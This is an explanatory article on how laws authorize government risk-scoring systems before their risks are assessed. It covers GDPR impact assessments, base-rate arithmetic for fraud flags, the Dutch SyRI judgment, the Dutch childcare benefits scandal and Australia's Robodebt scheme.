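# Laws that authorize government AI before its risks are assessed

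## How a law authorizes an AI use, and when its risks can be assessed

Governments use artificial intelligence, and similar but simpler statistical software, to choose which benefit claimants to investigate, rank prisoners by how likely they are to reoffend, search police records and recognise faces on camera. A public body needs legal authority for such a use. Sometimes a legislature grants it through an authorizing law, which is a statute, decree or regulation that permits or orders the body to use a system. Otherwise, the body relies on powers it already has. A risk analysis is a separate, documented examination, made before use, of how the system can fail and whom it can harm. A parliament can authorize a system before anyone has analysed its risks, and quite often does so before the system has been built.

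Whether risks are assessed before or after a law authorizes an AI system matters because the people affected can rarely opt out. A welfare claimant, for example, cannot take her claim to a different agency. Hickok (2022), in *Public procurement of artificial intelligence systems*, adds that people with so much less power than the state also cannot easily challenge its purchase of the system.

### From policy idea to full use

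Most cases follow roughly the same steps, though some skip one or two. A ministry has a policy idea and drafts a bill. Parliament votes on it. The government then issues a decree with the details. An agency buys or builds the software, tries it in a pilot (limited real use, meant to produce evidence), and then puts it into full use.

At the idea stage there is no software to test, but officials can already estimate the base rate, which is the share of the population that actually has the trait the system will look for. One way to do this is to audit a random sample of files. Officials can also decide what will happen to people the system flags, which matters because stopping a payment does much more harm than asking for a missing payslip.

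A bill adds the purpose, the categories of data and the people covered. That is enough to estimate how many people will be affected and to ask whether the problem justifies the intrusion. The EU's 2019 regulation requiring two fingerprints in every national identity card illustrates this, although it involves no AI. According to the court paragraphs in FRA's *CJEU Case C-61/22 / Judgment* (2024), a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency, the European Commission estimated in its impact assessment that the regulation would affect up to 370 million out of 440 million people. The EU institutions' own privacy regulator compared this with the 38,870 fraudulent cards that authorities had detected between 2013 and 2017. It could make that comparison without access to a fingerprint scanner.

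The vote is the last point at which legislators can easily attach conditions, such as an expiry date or a duty to test, though it adds no technical knowledge. The decree then usually specifies which data fields the agency may use and how long it may keep them. An analyst can then check whether the records are accurate and whether a seemingly neutral field, such as a postcode, acts as a proxy for ethnicity, but still has no error rate to assess.

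In principle, an agency can learn a model's error rate at purchase. If the model already exists, the agency can validate it by testing its predictions against known outcomes in data that the developers did not use to build it. In practice, buyers often get less information than such a test would provide. In the ordinary procurement that Hickok describes, the public body requests information and prices, does the due diligence its own rules require and awards the contract. She would add an impact assessment, published before the decision to deploy, so that the people affected can object in time to influence that decision. She also notes that US federal acquisition rules exclude source code and algorithms from one class of technical data that the government obtains from suppliers, and that public bodies often lack staff who can interpret such material.

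A pilot can show what validation cannot, especially how officials behave once they have a score. France's tax authority tried software that looks for undeclared swimming pools on aerial photographs in nine regions before extending it across the mainland. Full use produces the richest evidence, through complaints, audits and lawsuits, but by then the harm has already been done. Early test results can also become outdated, because some models keep learning from new data.

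An agency learns more about the risks as it moves through this sequence, but it also becomes less free to act on what it learns. By the time it can measure whom the system wrongly flags, it has usually signed a contract and promised savings.

### Three kinds of legal authority

How much a legislature can examine depends on what it is voting on.

Some laws name the system or describe its data processing closely enough to identify it. The Dutch legislation on SyRI, a system for scoring the risk of welfare fraud, did this. Members of parliament voting on such a law at least know they are authorizing risk scoring, and can argue about the data and the safeguards.

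Other laws order an agency to build a new system. The US First Step Act of 2018 gave the Justice Department 210 days to produce a tool for assessing prisoners. Because the tool did not yet exist, legislators could not check its error rate before they voted. They could still specify in the law what the agency must prove before it relies on the tool, and set a deadline for proving it.

Finally, an agency may stretch a general power, such as the power to collect debts or prevent crime, to cover a new technology. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automated the calculation of supposed welfare debts, had no specific law behind it. In such cases, there is no bill to assess and no legislative debate where someone could raise the risks. Unless another rule requires a risk analysis, the agency is the first to examine the risks, if it does so at all.

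### Assessing a bill and assessing a system

An assessment of a bill covers whether the planned use has a legitimate aim, whether the state needs the data to achieve it, and how many people it would affect. An assessment of the system itself covers how often the model errs, on which groups, and what caseworkers do with its output. The two overlap, but doing one well does not answer the questions in the other. European data protection law includes both, but one provision allows an assessment of the bill to replace an assessment of the system.

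The main instrument is the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Article 35(1) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires one before the start of any type of processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The controller, which is the body that decides why and how to process the data, must carry it out. Article 35(3) gives examples that fit most government AI: extensive automated profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, large-scale use of sensitive or criminal-record data, and large-scale systematic monitoring of public places.

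The Article 29 Working Party, the EU advisory body that preceded the European Data Protection Board, offered a rule of thumb for less obvious cases. Its *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017) list nine warning signs and advise that two will usually make a DPIA necessary. A welfare fraud scoring system would typically show at least four: it evaluates people, works on a large scale, combines datasets, and concerns people in a weak position relative to the body that holds their data.

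Under Article 35(7), a DPIA must at least describe the planned processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks, and set out the measures planned to address them. The list does not include error rates or validation. The controller does not have to publish the DPIA. If the DPIA shows a high risk that the controller has not mitigated, the controller must consult the data protection regulator under Article 36. The regulator then has eight weeks, extendable by six, to give written advice, and can also use its enforcement powers.

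Article 35(10) of the GDPR exempts a controller from the duties in paragraphs 1 to 7 when three conditions are met, unless the member state decides otherwise. The controller must be a public body processing data under a legal obligation or for a public task, the law behind this must regulate the specific processing operation, and those preparing that law must have already carried out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) as part of a general impact assessment. The United Kingdom kept a version of this rule after leaving the EU.

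An assessment made while a law is being adopted usually comes before any agency has bought or trained a model. A ministry can nonetheless fill in all four headings of Article 35(7) from the text of its bill, because they refer to "envisaged" operations and "envisaged" measures. This is fairly harmless for the fingerprint rule, because the law prescribes two fingerprints on a chip and the bill therefore describes nearly the whole system. It is a bigger problem for a predictive model, because the law fixes the model's purpose and perhaps its data, but the errors come from training, which happens later.

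The Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU data protection regulators, warned in a footnote that a DPIA done at the legislative stage will probably need review before the system starts, because parliament may have amended the bill and the technical details may not have existed when it passed. This is guidance, and the exemption in Article 35(10) does not require such a review. Paragraph 11, which requires a controller to review its processing when the risk changes, still applies under the exemption, but an agency could argue that a first model is not a "change". A Dutch court considered Article 35(10) in its 2020 ruling on SyRI.

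The European Data Protection Board's *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026), released for consultation in March, comes with instructions for controllers to list the assets that do the processing, including models, and to give metrics or thresholds for data quality. Controllers must also state whether each safeguard is planned, partly in place or working, and provide evidence for those that are working. A ministry that has drafted a bill but does not yet have a system could mark every safeguard as "planned" and leave the metrics blank.

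Article 35 apparently does not oblige a parliament to make an assessment of its own. An applicant in Wiesbaden, Germany, who wanted an identity card without his fingerprints, challenged the 2019 regulation, and the German court asked whether EU lawmakers had breached Article 35(10) in adopting it. In March 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that they could not have, because the regulation did not itself process data but only provided for member states to do so, and Article 35(1) therefore did not apply to its adoption. (The court struck the regulation down because it had the wrong legal basis, but kept it in effect until it was replaced.) An advocate general, who advises the judges before they rule, had also argued that the GDPR could not bind EU lawmakers when they adopted the identity card regulation, because the two laws rank equally. That argument would not apply to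 a national parliament, whose statutes rank below EU law, but the court's reasoning probably would, since a national statute does not process data either. A parliament that skips the assessment therefore seems to face no penalty under Article 35, but the agency loses the exemption and has to do its own DPIA.

Article 36(4) of the GDPR requires a member state to consult its data protection regulator while preparing legislation that relates to data processing. The regulator can object, but Article 36(4) gives it no veto and does not require any testing. Assessments at the legislative stage remain largely a matter of political habit, and even the EU does not always carry them out in full. According to *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the EU data protection authorities regretted that a proposal to amend the GDPR itself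 came without a full impact assessment.

Police forces, prosecutors and prisons follow a parallel set of rules when they process data for law enforcement. Article 27 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/680 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) requires member states to make these bodies carry out a DPIA before any high-risk processing. The required contents are less detailed than the GDPR's and omit necessity and proportionality. But the article has no counterpart to the GDPR's Article 35(10), so on the directive's wording, an assessment of a police bill does not excuse the police from assessing the system. Article 28 of the directive repeats the duty to consult the regulator on draft laws. The EU AI Act has since added a separate assessment of fundamental rights for certain high-risk systems.

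### What a legislature can calculate before it votes

Some quantitative assessment is possible before a model exists. Suppose a bill would authorize screening 100,000 benefit claimants for fraud, and 1% of them are committing it. The ministry hopes for a tool that flags 80% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags only 5% of honest claimants, rates that sound good to most people.

| | Committing fraud | Honest | Total |
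|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 800 | 4,950 | 5,750 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 94,050 | 94,250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,750 people flagged, 800 are committing fraud, about 14%. The other 4,950 are false positives: people flagged who do not have the trait. The cause is the base rate. There are 99 honest claimants for every fraudster, so a small error rate among the honest produces far more flags than a high success rate among the guilty. If *p* is the base rate, *s* the share of fraudsters flagged and *f* the share of honest people flagged, the proportion of flags that are right is

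*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The formula also shows which improvements would help most. If the tool caught every fraudster but still wrongly flagged 5% of honest claimants, the proportion of correct flags would rise only to about 17%. Cutting that error rate to 1% instead would raise the proportion to about 45%. For half the flags to be correct, the tool could wrongly flag no more than about 0.8% of honest claimants.

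Any member of parliament could do this calculation before voting. The base rate can come from random audits, and if the two performance figures are unknown, members can use the ones the ministry hopes for, since even those give 4,950 wrongly flagged people. The result is relevant to what the bill lets the agency do with a flag. If six flags in seven are wrong, letting the agency suspend payments because of a flag is much more serious than letting it ask for a document. Legislators could also set a limit on false positives in the law and allow the tool to be used only if it meets that limit. The wrong flags are among the risks that, in the EDPB's words, exist "even if everything works exactly as designed".

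The calculation doesn't show which honest claimants make up the 4,950 false positives. An average error rate of 5% could mean 3% for four fifths of honest claimants and 13% for the remaining fifth. Then 2,574 of the false positives, more than half, would fall on one fifth of the honest population, and every figure in the table would stay the same. Finding such a split requires the model, records of real claimants and the true outcomes of past investigations, so nobody can do it by reading a bill. An agency is unlikely to have all three until around the time of purchase.

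## The Dutch SyRI law on welfare fraud scoring

Dutch public bodies used Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI, roughly "risk indication system") to link their records and choose people to investigate for benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law. Officials had been matching files like this for about ten years before parliament passed a law on it. The government also carried out a privacy assessment while developing the policy, so it did consider some risks in advance. A court still struck the rules down in 2020, mainly because nobody outside the government could check how the scoring worked.

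### Data matching before the law

In 2003 the tax authority, benefit agencies, municipalities, prosecutors and other bodies agreed to run joint "intervention teams" against fraud. *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the Hague District Court judgment that later ended SyRI, describes how these teams used data. In the Waterproof project, which started in 2005, officials checked the living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities by linking water companies' consumption figures to the water boards' records, since a home that uses hardly any water may be empty. The Dutch data protection authority criticised the project. The social security investigation service then created a separate environment called the "black box", where it linked files for the regional teams and developed risk profiles from them until 2010.

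Between 2008 and 2014, the teams carried out 160 projects, 22 of them with SyRI or one of its precursors. In 19 of the 21 completed projects, they took a neighbourhood approach, investigating several addresses in one area. The minister described the aim as partly social because the teams would also offer care to residents who tended to avoid it.

Because SyRI was already in use, parliament could reasonably have asked the ministry for a count of its years of flags and investigations. The ministry estimated in the explanatory memorandum to the bill, the Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2013), that the intervention projects completed in 2010 had brought in just over €23 million. That figure covers intervention projects of every kind, with or without SyRI, and does not show how many households the teams investigated without finding anything wrong.

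### Advice on the bill

The bill amended the SUWI Act, which governs how the Dutch work and benefit agencies are organised. The Raad van State (2013), the Council of State that advises the government on legislation, had reviewed a draft in December 2012 and found its purpose broad and vague. The draft covered social security, labour law, taxes, allowances and "related abuses", and left unclear whether an abuse had to be deliberate. The council considered this purpose too general to meet Dutch data protection law or the European Convention on Human Rights, because citizens could not tell what the government might use their data for.

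The council also raised a statistical objection. The draft let the minister report anyone with an "increased risk" of abuse, but a person with two traits linked to fraud may still be unlikely to commit it, and reporting that person could be a disproportionate intrusion. Suppose that 1% of claimants commit fraud, and that each of two traits is three times as common among them as among honest claimants, independently of the other. Someone with both traits then has about an 8% chance of being a fraudster, which is eight times the average risk, but more than nine in ten such people are honest. The council added in a footnote that the ministry had discussed proportionality without considering that it might report a large group of people whose risk was only slightly raised.

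The minister replied in March 2013. He narrowed the purpose, dropped "related abuses" and required agencies to report back on what their investigations found. He also conceded that the draft's name for the system, the "anonymous" risk indication system, did not fit how it worked, and he changed it. But he kept the "increased risk" criterion and clarified it with examples in the explanatory notes. The memorandum's examples of indicators include a bank balance that rises sharply within a year, and two claimants who live together while registered at different addresses. The examples do not show how often such indicators are right.

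The data protection authority also advised on the bill. Its advice led to a list of the kinds of data SyRI could use and, in part, to the rules on destroying data afterwards, according to the explanatory note to the later decree.

The lower house's social affairs committee put written questions to the government about the bill. In its report, the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag* (2013), the committee declared the bill ready for public debate provided that the government answered them adequately. Members of the VVD, a governing party, asked how SyRI under the new law would differ from its existing use under the agreement between the agencies. By the ministry's own account, the bill mostly put a working practice into law, adjusted it to the data protection authority's views and opened it to more agencies. The act dates from 9 October 2013 and took effect on 1 January 2014.

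### The decree and the privacy assessment

The act left the list of data and the conditions for each project to a decree. In February 2014, four months after the act, the data protection authority objected to the draft decree and advised the government not to submit it in that form. It wanted a fuller explanation of why the processing was proportionate. In the explanatory note to the decree, Staatsblad's *Besluit van 1 september 2014 tot wijziging van het Besluit SUWI* (2014), the minister answered that proportionality had already been weighed at the level of the act. The authority also wanted the government to specify in advance which personal data it would select. The minister agreed with the principle but said the selection would differ between projects and the participants would have to make it each time.

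The Raad van State (2014) reviewed the draft decree that May. The draft allowed 17 categories of data, and the council could hardly think of any personal data that fell outside them. To the council, the list seemed less like a limit than a way to keep as much room as possible to use data. The minister tightened some definitions but kept the breadth, arguing that projects could have different themes and that excluding data in advance was undesirable. The council also asked whether the government should tell people about a report on them after the investigation ended. The minister declined, saying that telling them would take disproportionate effort and could reveal the agencies' methods to "calculating citizens".

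When the council called the bill's purpose vague, the minister said that each partnership would define its own aim. When the data protection authority asked for a justification in the decree, he referred it back to the act. In court, the State later defended the lack of an assessment for each project by pointing to its assessment of the act. Each answer is defensible on its own, but together they meant that nobody had to examine the specific model and files used in a specific place.

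The government carried out a privacy impact assessment of the act, a forerunner of the DPIA, while developing the policy. According to the summary in the Staatsblad, it examined whether the processing was necessary and how it would affect data protection, particularly data minimisation, purpose limitation, security and the rights of the people concerned. The summary does not mention error rates, validation or the possibility that the indicators would flag some groups more than others. The minister did not plan to evaluate SyRI until 2020, as part of a regular review of the whole SUWI Act.

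### How a SyRI project worked

A project began when two or more of the participating bodies asked the minister to use SyRI. They had to state their aim, the data each would supply, and the indicators and risk model they wanted to use. The steering group of the intervention teams advised the minister, who announced the start of the project in the Government Gazette.

The participants then sent their files to the Inlichtingenbureau, a foundation that handles data exchange for municipalities. The files could cover work, tax, property, housing, debts, pensions, education, benefits and fines, among other subjects. For health insurance, they could show only whether someone was insured. The foundation replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes, kept the key in a separate file, linked the records and ran them through the risk model.

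The State explained in court that the model awarded points for each indicator. The number of points depended partly on how rare the indicator was, with rarer indicators earning more. Officials set a cut-off score in advance, and cases below it did not count as hits. Rarity is not evidence of fraud, though weighting by it makes some sense because a circumstance that applies to half a neighbourhood cannot single anyone out. One of the government's examples was a person with several lock-up garages who had registered multiple vehicles in a short time. That is rare among honest people, but it may be nearly as rare among fraudsters. A sound score would depend on how much more often the pattern occurs among people who commit fraud than among people who do not, and only past investigations can show that.

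For cases above the cut-off, the foundation restored the names and passed the data to an analysis unit of the Social Affairs and Employment Inspectorate. The foundation then had four weeks to destroy the files it still held. Human analysts reviewed the cases by name. The ministry expected them to discard some, acknowledging in the memorandum that any model with fixed indicators can produce chance hits with an innocent explanation. The remaining cases became risk reports, which marked a person or company as worth investigating. These went to the participating agencies and, on request, to the police and prosecutors. No agency could base an enforcement decision on a risk report alone.

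The government did not tell people individually that SyRI had processed their data or that a risk report about them existed. Reports stayed in a register for two years, and people could ask whether they were in it, although officials could refuse to answer during an investigation. As the Raad van State had pointed out, someone whose investigation led to no penalty would be unlikely to hear about the report, and so would not think to ask. Complaints were therefore unlikely to reveal false positives. The best chance of finding them was the feedback that agencies had to give the minister, within 20 months of a project's start, on how useful the reports had been and, where available, their results.

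### Five projects in "problem" districts

The government launched five projects under the new law from 2015. One targeted address fraud in the Afrikaander neighbourhood of Rotterdam. Three used the neighbourhood approach in Capelle aan den IJssel, Haarlem's Schalkwijk district, and Rotterdam's Bloemhof and Hillesluis neighbourhoods. The fifth was called G.A.L.O.P. II. At the court hearing, the State confirmed that it had used SyRI only in districts labelled as problem areas.

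It is not clear what the projects detected. The claimants in the court case said the projects had produced no results. The judges rejected the argument that included this claim, but did not establish what the projects had found. Their judgment contains no count of flags, investigations or proven fraud, so SyRI's false positive rate cannot be calculated from it.

The choice of districts drew the sharpest criticism. *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* (Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken, 2021) cites the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty, who warned of a "surveillance state for the poor". The claimants described a loop in which investigators look harder in certain neighbourhoods and so find more irregularities there, which confirms the neighbourhoods' reputation and stigmatises everyone who lives in them. The loop would also have affected the model, which the ministry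 could adjust using feedback from earlier projects. All of that feedback came from the same kind of district, so it could not show how well the indicators worked elsewhere.

### The judgment of 5 February 2020

A coalition of civil society groups sued the State in March 2018, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. Two writers sued as individuals, but The Hague District Court declared their claims inadmissible because they had not made it plausible that SyRI had processed their data. (With a system that notified nobody, few people could have done so.)

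The judges decided the case under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with that right only if doing so has a proper basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society, which includes being proportionate. The judges left open whether the SyRI rules were accessible and foreseeable enough to count as a proper legal basis, because the rules failed the necessity test anyway.

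The judges accepted several of the State's arguments. They agreed that fraud was a serious problem, citing uncontested figures of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud, and they thought the government should use new techniques against it. They also found the purpose clause, as parliament finally adopted it, specific enough. And they rejected the suggestion that Article 8 required the State to establish beforehand that SyRI worked, because they saw no such requirement in the case law of the European Court of Human Rights.

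The State lost because the judges could not verify what SyRI did. It kept the risk model and the indicators secret so that people could not adjust their behaviour to them. It told the judges that the model was a simple decision tree, that the inspectorate had validated it, and that the indicators had proved themselves in practice. The judges could not check these claims because the legislation did not explain the validation and the State supplied no objectively verifiable information about the model during the case. The judgment does not make clear whether "validated" meant that the inspectorate had tested the model on new cases or only that it had found the indicators useful.

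The judges held that the law had to provide either insight into the model and indicators or other safeguards to make up for the lack of it. They declined to order the State to disclose the models used in two projects. A review by an independent body with full access might therefore have partly satisfied them, though they did not say what would have been enough.

The law required no such review. Each agency had to check whether a project needed the files it supplied, but nobody had to assess the files in combination. This left a gap because files that reveal little separately can describe a person's life in detail once linked. The steering group's advice was not binding, and its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud. The inspectorate sat on the group, could take part in projects, and decided which cases became risk reports. The data protection authority could only exercise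 general supervision afterwards.

In paragraphs 6.103 to 6.105, the judges considered the State's argument that it had carried out a data protection impact assessment for the act and so, under Article 35(10) of the GDPR, did not need one for each project. They would not accept this without further explanation. The assessment dated from before the GDPR applied, and they could not tell from the available information whether it met the GDPR's requirements. The State had also not explained why it made no assessment for each project when the intrusion was so serious. The judges remarked that, as far as they knew, there had been only five projects, which suggests they did not think the extra work would have been much of a burden.

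The judges found that the State had not justified replacing an assessment of the law's use with an assessment of the law itself, but they did not rule that this can never be done. Their reasoning still shows a practical weakness in the State's position. The earlier assessment could not have covered the district, files and indicators of a particular project, because the participants had not yet chosen them.

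The judges did not rule on whether SyRI breached specific provisions of the GDPR, including its restrictions on automated decisions, or the Convention rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy. They saw a risk that SyRI would make biased connections, based for example on low socio-economic status or an immigrant background, but they could not assess whether the safeguards were enough to counter it because nobody could inspect the model. They did not find that SyRI had discriminated, and they said that using it only in problem districts was not necessarily disproportionate.

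The court declared that Section 65 of the SUWI Act and the SyRI chapter of the decree had no binding effect. Section 64, which lets agencies form partnerships and exchange data to combat fraud, remained in force. The claimants did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone.

### The WGS

A broader data-sharing law followed, the Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden (WGS), or act on data processing by partnerships. It gives four kinds of partnership a legal basis for pooling and analysing personal data: the Financial Expertise Centre, which protects the integrity of the financial sector; iCOV, which traces criminal and unexplained wealth; the regional centres against organised crime; and the "care and safety houses", where care providers, municipalities and the justice system discuss people with complex problems. The intervention teams that used SyRI are not among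 them.

In 2021, Appelman and colleagues considered the legislation proposed after the judgment arguably more invasive than SyRI. The data protection authority urged the Senate that year to reject the WGS. The Senate's president had already asked the Council of State for a further opinion in July, and the council delivered it in November as *Verzoek om voorlichting met betrekking tot het wetsvoorstel Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (Raad van State, 2021). The Senate passed the bill in 2024, and it has been in force since March 2025.

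## Benefit systems without a specific law: Dutch childcare benefits and Australia's Robodebt

SyRI was based on a statute and a decree, and it had gone through several rounds of official advice. No specific law covered the risk model that the Dutch tax authority used on childcare benefits, or Robodebt, the Australian scheme for calculating welfare debts. The agencies relied on general powers to pay benefits and reclaim overpayments, and both systems did far more documented harm than SyRI. A hasty authorizing law therefore cannot be the root cause of such failures, although the lack of a law mattered a great deal in Australia.

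### Dutch childcare benefit and the model behind the checks

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit, which covers part of the cost of registered childcare. A general act on income-related benefits, in force since 2005, put a branch of the tax authority called Toeslagen ("benefits") in charge of paying and reclaiming it. Toeslagen pays an advance within eight weeks, before it has had time to check the claim, and settles the final amount long afterwards. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) explains in its 2020 investigation, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, that paying before checking was a political choice that left the system open to abuse. In one notorious case, a gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and kept most of the money. Politicians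 wanted tighter control.

Toeslagen started using its risk classification model in April 2013. A parliamentary paper that year listed it among the measures against organised benefit fraud, so members of parliament could have known about it. But they had no bill to vote on, and the official advisers who later objected to SyRI's decree had no draft to review.

The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect claims. Every month, before the payment run, it compared new and changed claims with those examples, using a few dozen indicators such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare provider. Each indicator carried points on a scorecard, and the total gave a risk score between 0 and 1. Toeslagen said that caseworkers checked essentially every claim above 0.8, plus the highest-scoring claims below that. One employee described the selection as the top 100.

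A high score sent the claim to a caseworker for review but did not decide it. The caseworker usually asked the parent for documents. Until the review ended, Toeslagen paid nothing on a new claim and kept paying the old amount on a change to an existing one. The caseworker could not see which indicators had produced the score, and so could not tell whether the claim had been flagged for a good reason.

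One of the indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. Nationality has some legal relevance, because a foreign parent must be living in the Netherlands lawfully to receive the benefit. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence and treated being non-Dutch as a risk in itself, although that alone was never enough for a high score. Toeslagen dropped the nationality indicator in October 2018, after retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors. The tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013, but the regulator could confirm this only from March 2016, because nobody had documented the earlier training.

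### How small errors became large debts

The model determined who was checked, but the size of the debt depended on how officials and judges read the benefit rules. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and until late 2019 those who could not prove they had paid their full share could lose the benefit for the whole year.

Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000, of which the benefit covers €10,000, and the parent can prove that she paid €1,800 of her €2,000 share. If Toeslagen reduced the benefit in proportion to the proven costs, she would owe about €170. Under the all-or-nothing reading, she would owe the full €10,000, and the same amount for every other year with a similar gap. The Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, upheld this reading until October 2019, when it ruled that the law did allow a proportionate reduction.

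Toeslagen could also refuse a personal payment plan to a parent it had labeled as having acted with "intent or gross negligence". During some periods, a debt above a certain amount was enough for the label. A parent could thus owe a large sum because of the all-or-nothing reading, and officials would take the size of the sum as a sign of bad faith. The benefits agency's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), reports that officials applied the label after 3,085 of the 26,054 childcare claims that the model had selected, or 12%. For rent benefit, which used the same kind of model, the figure was below 1%.

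Officials also skipped steps that protected claimants. By law they had to ask for missing documents, send a reminder, and stop the benefit only after the reminder's deadline had passed. In some work streams they stopped the benefit in the reminder letter itself. In the study's sample of childcare claims selected by the model, 221 parents sent no reply or an incomplete one, and only 71 of them got a reminder.

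### How much of the harm came from the model

Between 2013 and 2019 the model selected nearly 93,000 claims for childcare and rent benefit, and caseworkers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of them. That rate is weak evidence of the model's accuracy, because a caseworker applying the strict rules could stop a valid claim over a missing receipt. The agency has concluded that it can no longer determine whether the model was right to select a particular claim, so the model's false positive rate will probably never be known. If decisions of this kind also supplied the training examples of "incorrect" claims, the model may have learned to select parents who struggled with paperwork.

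Most victims seem to have got into trouble without being selected by the model. Of the roughly 80,000 people it selected, about 5,500 were officially recognised as victims in January 2024. By October 2026 there were 44,000 recognised victims in total. The almost three years between the two counts are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Toeslagen also chose people to check in other ways. For example, a fraud team often investigated an entire childcare provider along with the parents who used it.

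The agency's 2024 study tried to isolate the effect of being selected by the model. It compared 600 childcare claims that the model had selected with 600 that officials had reviewed only because the benefit was large. Excluding claimants who were put in the sample because they already had victim status, 146 of 500 in the model group were recognised victims, compared with 145 of 500 in the other group. By most of the study's other measures, caseworkers were also no harsher on the model's selections. The main exception was a marker that sent all of a person's future changes to manual review. Caseworkers applied it to 233 of the 600 claims the model had selected and 186 of the 600 others.

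These results suggest that what happened to parents after selection depended little on how their claims were selected. But the researchers had filled both groups with equal numbers of stopped, reduced, unchanged and increased claims, so the comparison cannot show whether claims selected by the model were stopped or reduced more often. The agency's own staff read the files, although two outside professors checked the design and results.

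The model's distinct harm came from selecting who was exposed to these rules. An official analysis in 2022 found that the people selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality, and that another indicator, labelled "age-BSN" after the citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect. Dropping the nationality field had not made the selection fair. Still, a risk analysis limited to the software would have missed most of what ruined people, because it would not have covered what a parent could lose once a caseworker opened her file.

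### From denial to the cabinet's resignation

In 2016, a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered that the Dutch tax authority kept parents' second nationality in a spreadsheet. A nursery in Almere complained after half its parents lost their childcare benefit. Almost all of those who lost it were of foreign origin. Reporters at RTL Nieuws and Trouw pursued the story, according to a summary by the Dutch tax publisher Nextens.

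In July 2017 the tax authority told the data protection authority that it held no data on the second nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of Toeslagen admitted that these statements had been wrong or incomplete. Between those dates, the national ombudsman called the agency's approach disproportionately harsh.

In July 2020 the data protection authority found three violations: keeping records of second nationalities, using nationality in the model, and using nationality to look for organised fraud. It judged the last two discriminatory as well as unlawful, and noted that Toeslagen had been unable to show why it needed the data. Toeslagen permanently shut down the model that month because it did not comply with the GDPR. The junior finance minister accepted the findings, as she recalled in Ministerie van Financiën's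 *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021, and another €3.7 million in April 2022 over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Both fines were small compared with the compensation bill, and one part of the state paid them to another.

*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), the December 2020 report of parliament's first inquiry, concluded that officials had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It also blamed parliament and the courts. Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over the affair on 15 January 2021. A second inquiry reported in February 2024 that the model lacked statistically relevant indicators and did not correct for bias, and that officials had confused the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud.

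Compensation has taken longer than the scandal took to unfold. About 70,000 people have applied, and the budget is approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*, an October 2026 interview. The government wants to finish by the end of 2027. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that one foundation handling claims for additional damages completes about 300 a month and would need to complete at least 675 to meet that target. Sandra Palmen, the junior minister in charge, was one of the officials who warned early about the injustice.

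The compensation scheme has also had false positives. *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (Hart van Nederland, 2026) summarises a June 2026 report in the newspaper NRC, in which seven insiders said that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and paid each of them €30,000 or more. The ministry did not expressly dispute this, but said nobody could establish the number without reassessing every file. It does not plan to ask for the money back. The State's liability may grow. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), written by members of parliament, describes a ruling published on 25 November 2026 in which a court held the State liable for harm to the children of one affected parent.

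Toeslagen has meanwhile moved to assessing risks before it puts a model into regular use. By late 2024 it was running a second pilot of a new selection model for rent benefit, partly to gather the evidence it needed to complete a DPIA and a human rights assessment.

### Robodebt's averaging

Australia bases working-age benefits on what a person earns each fortnight, but employers' reports to the tax office often showed only a yearly total. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments agency Centrelink, compared the tax office's records with its own and asked people to explain any mismatch. Staff used to review about 20,000 files a year by hand, according to extracts from the later royal commission's report that the legal blog barnoldlaw published in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

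Robodebt, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, shifted most of that work to recipients. They had to supply pay details that could be several years old. When they did not, the department spread the tax office's income total evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

For example, someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and lawfully draw benefits for the other half. Her income for the year is A$26,000. Averaging spreads this evenly over 26 fortnights, so she is treated as earning A$1,000 in each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If, under simplified rules, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, someone earning A$1,000 is entitled to only A$50. Although she owed nothing, she would be charged with an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850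 in total.

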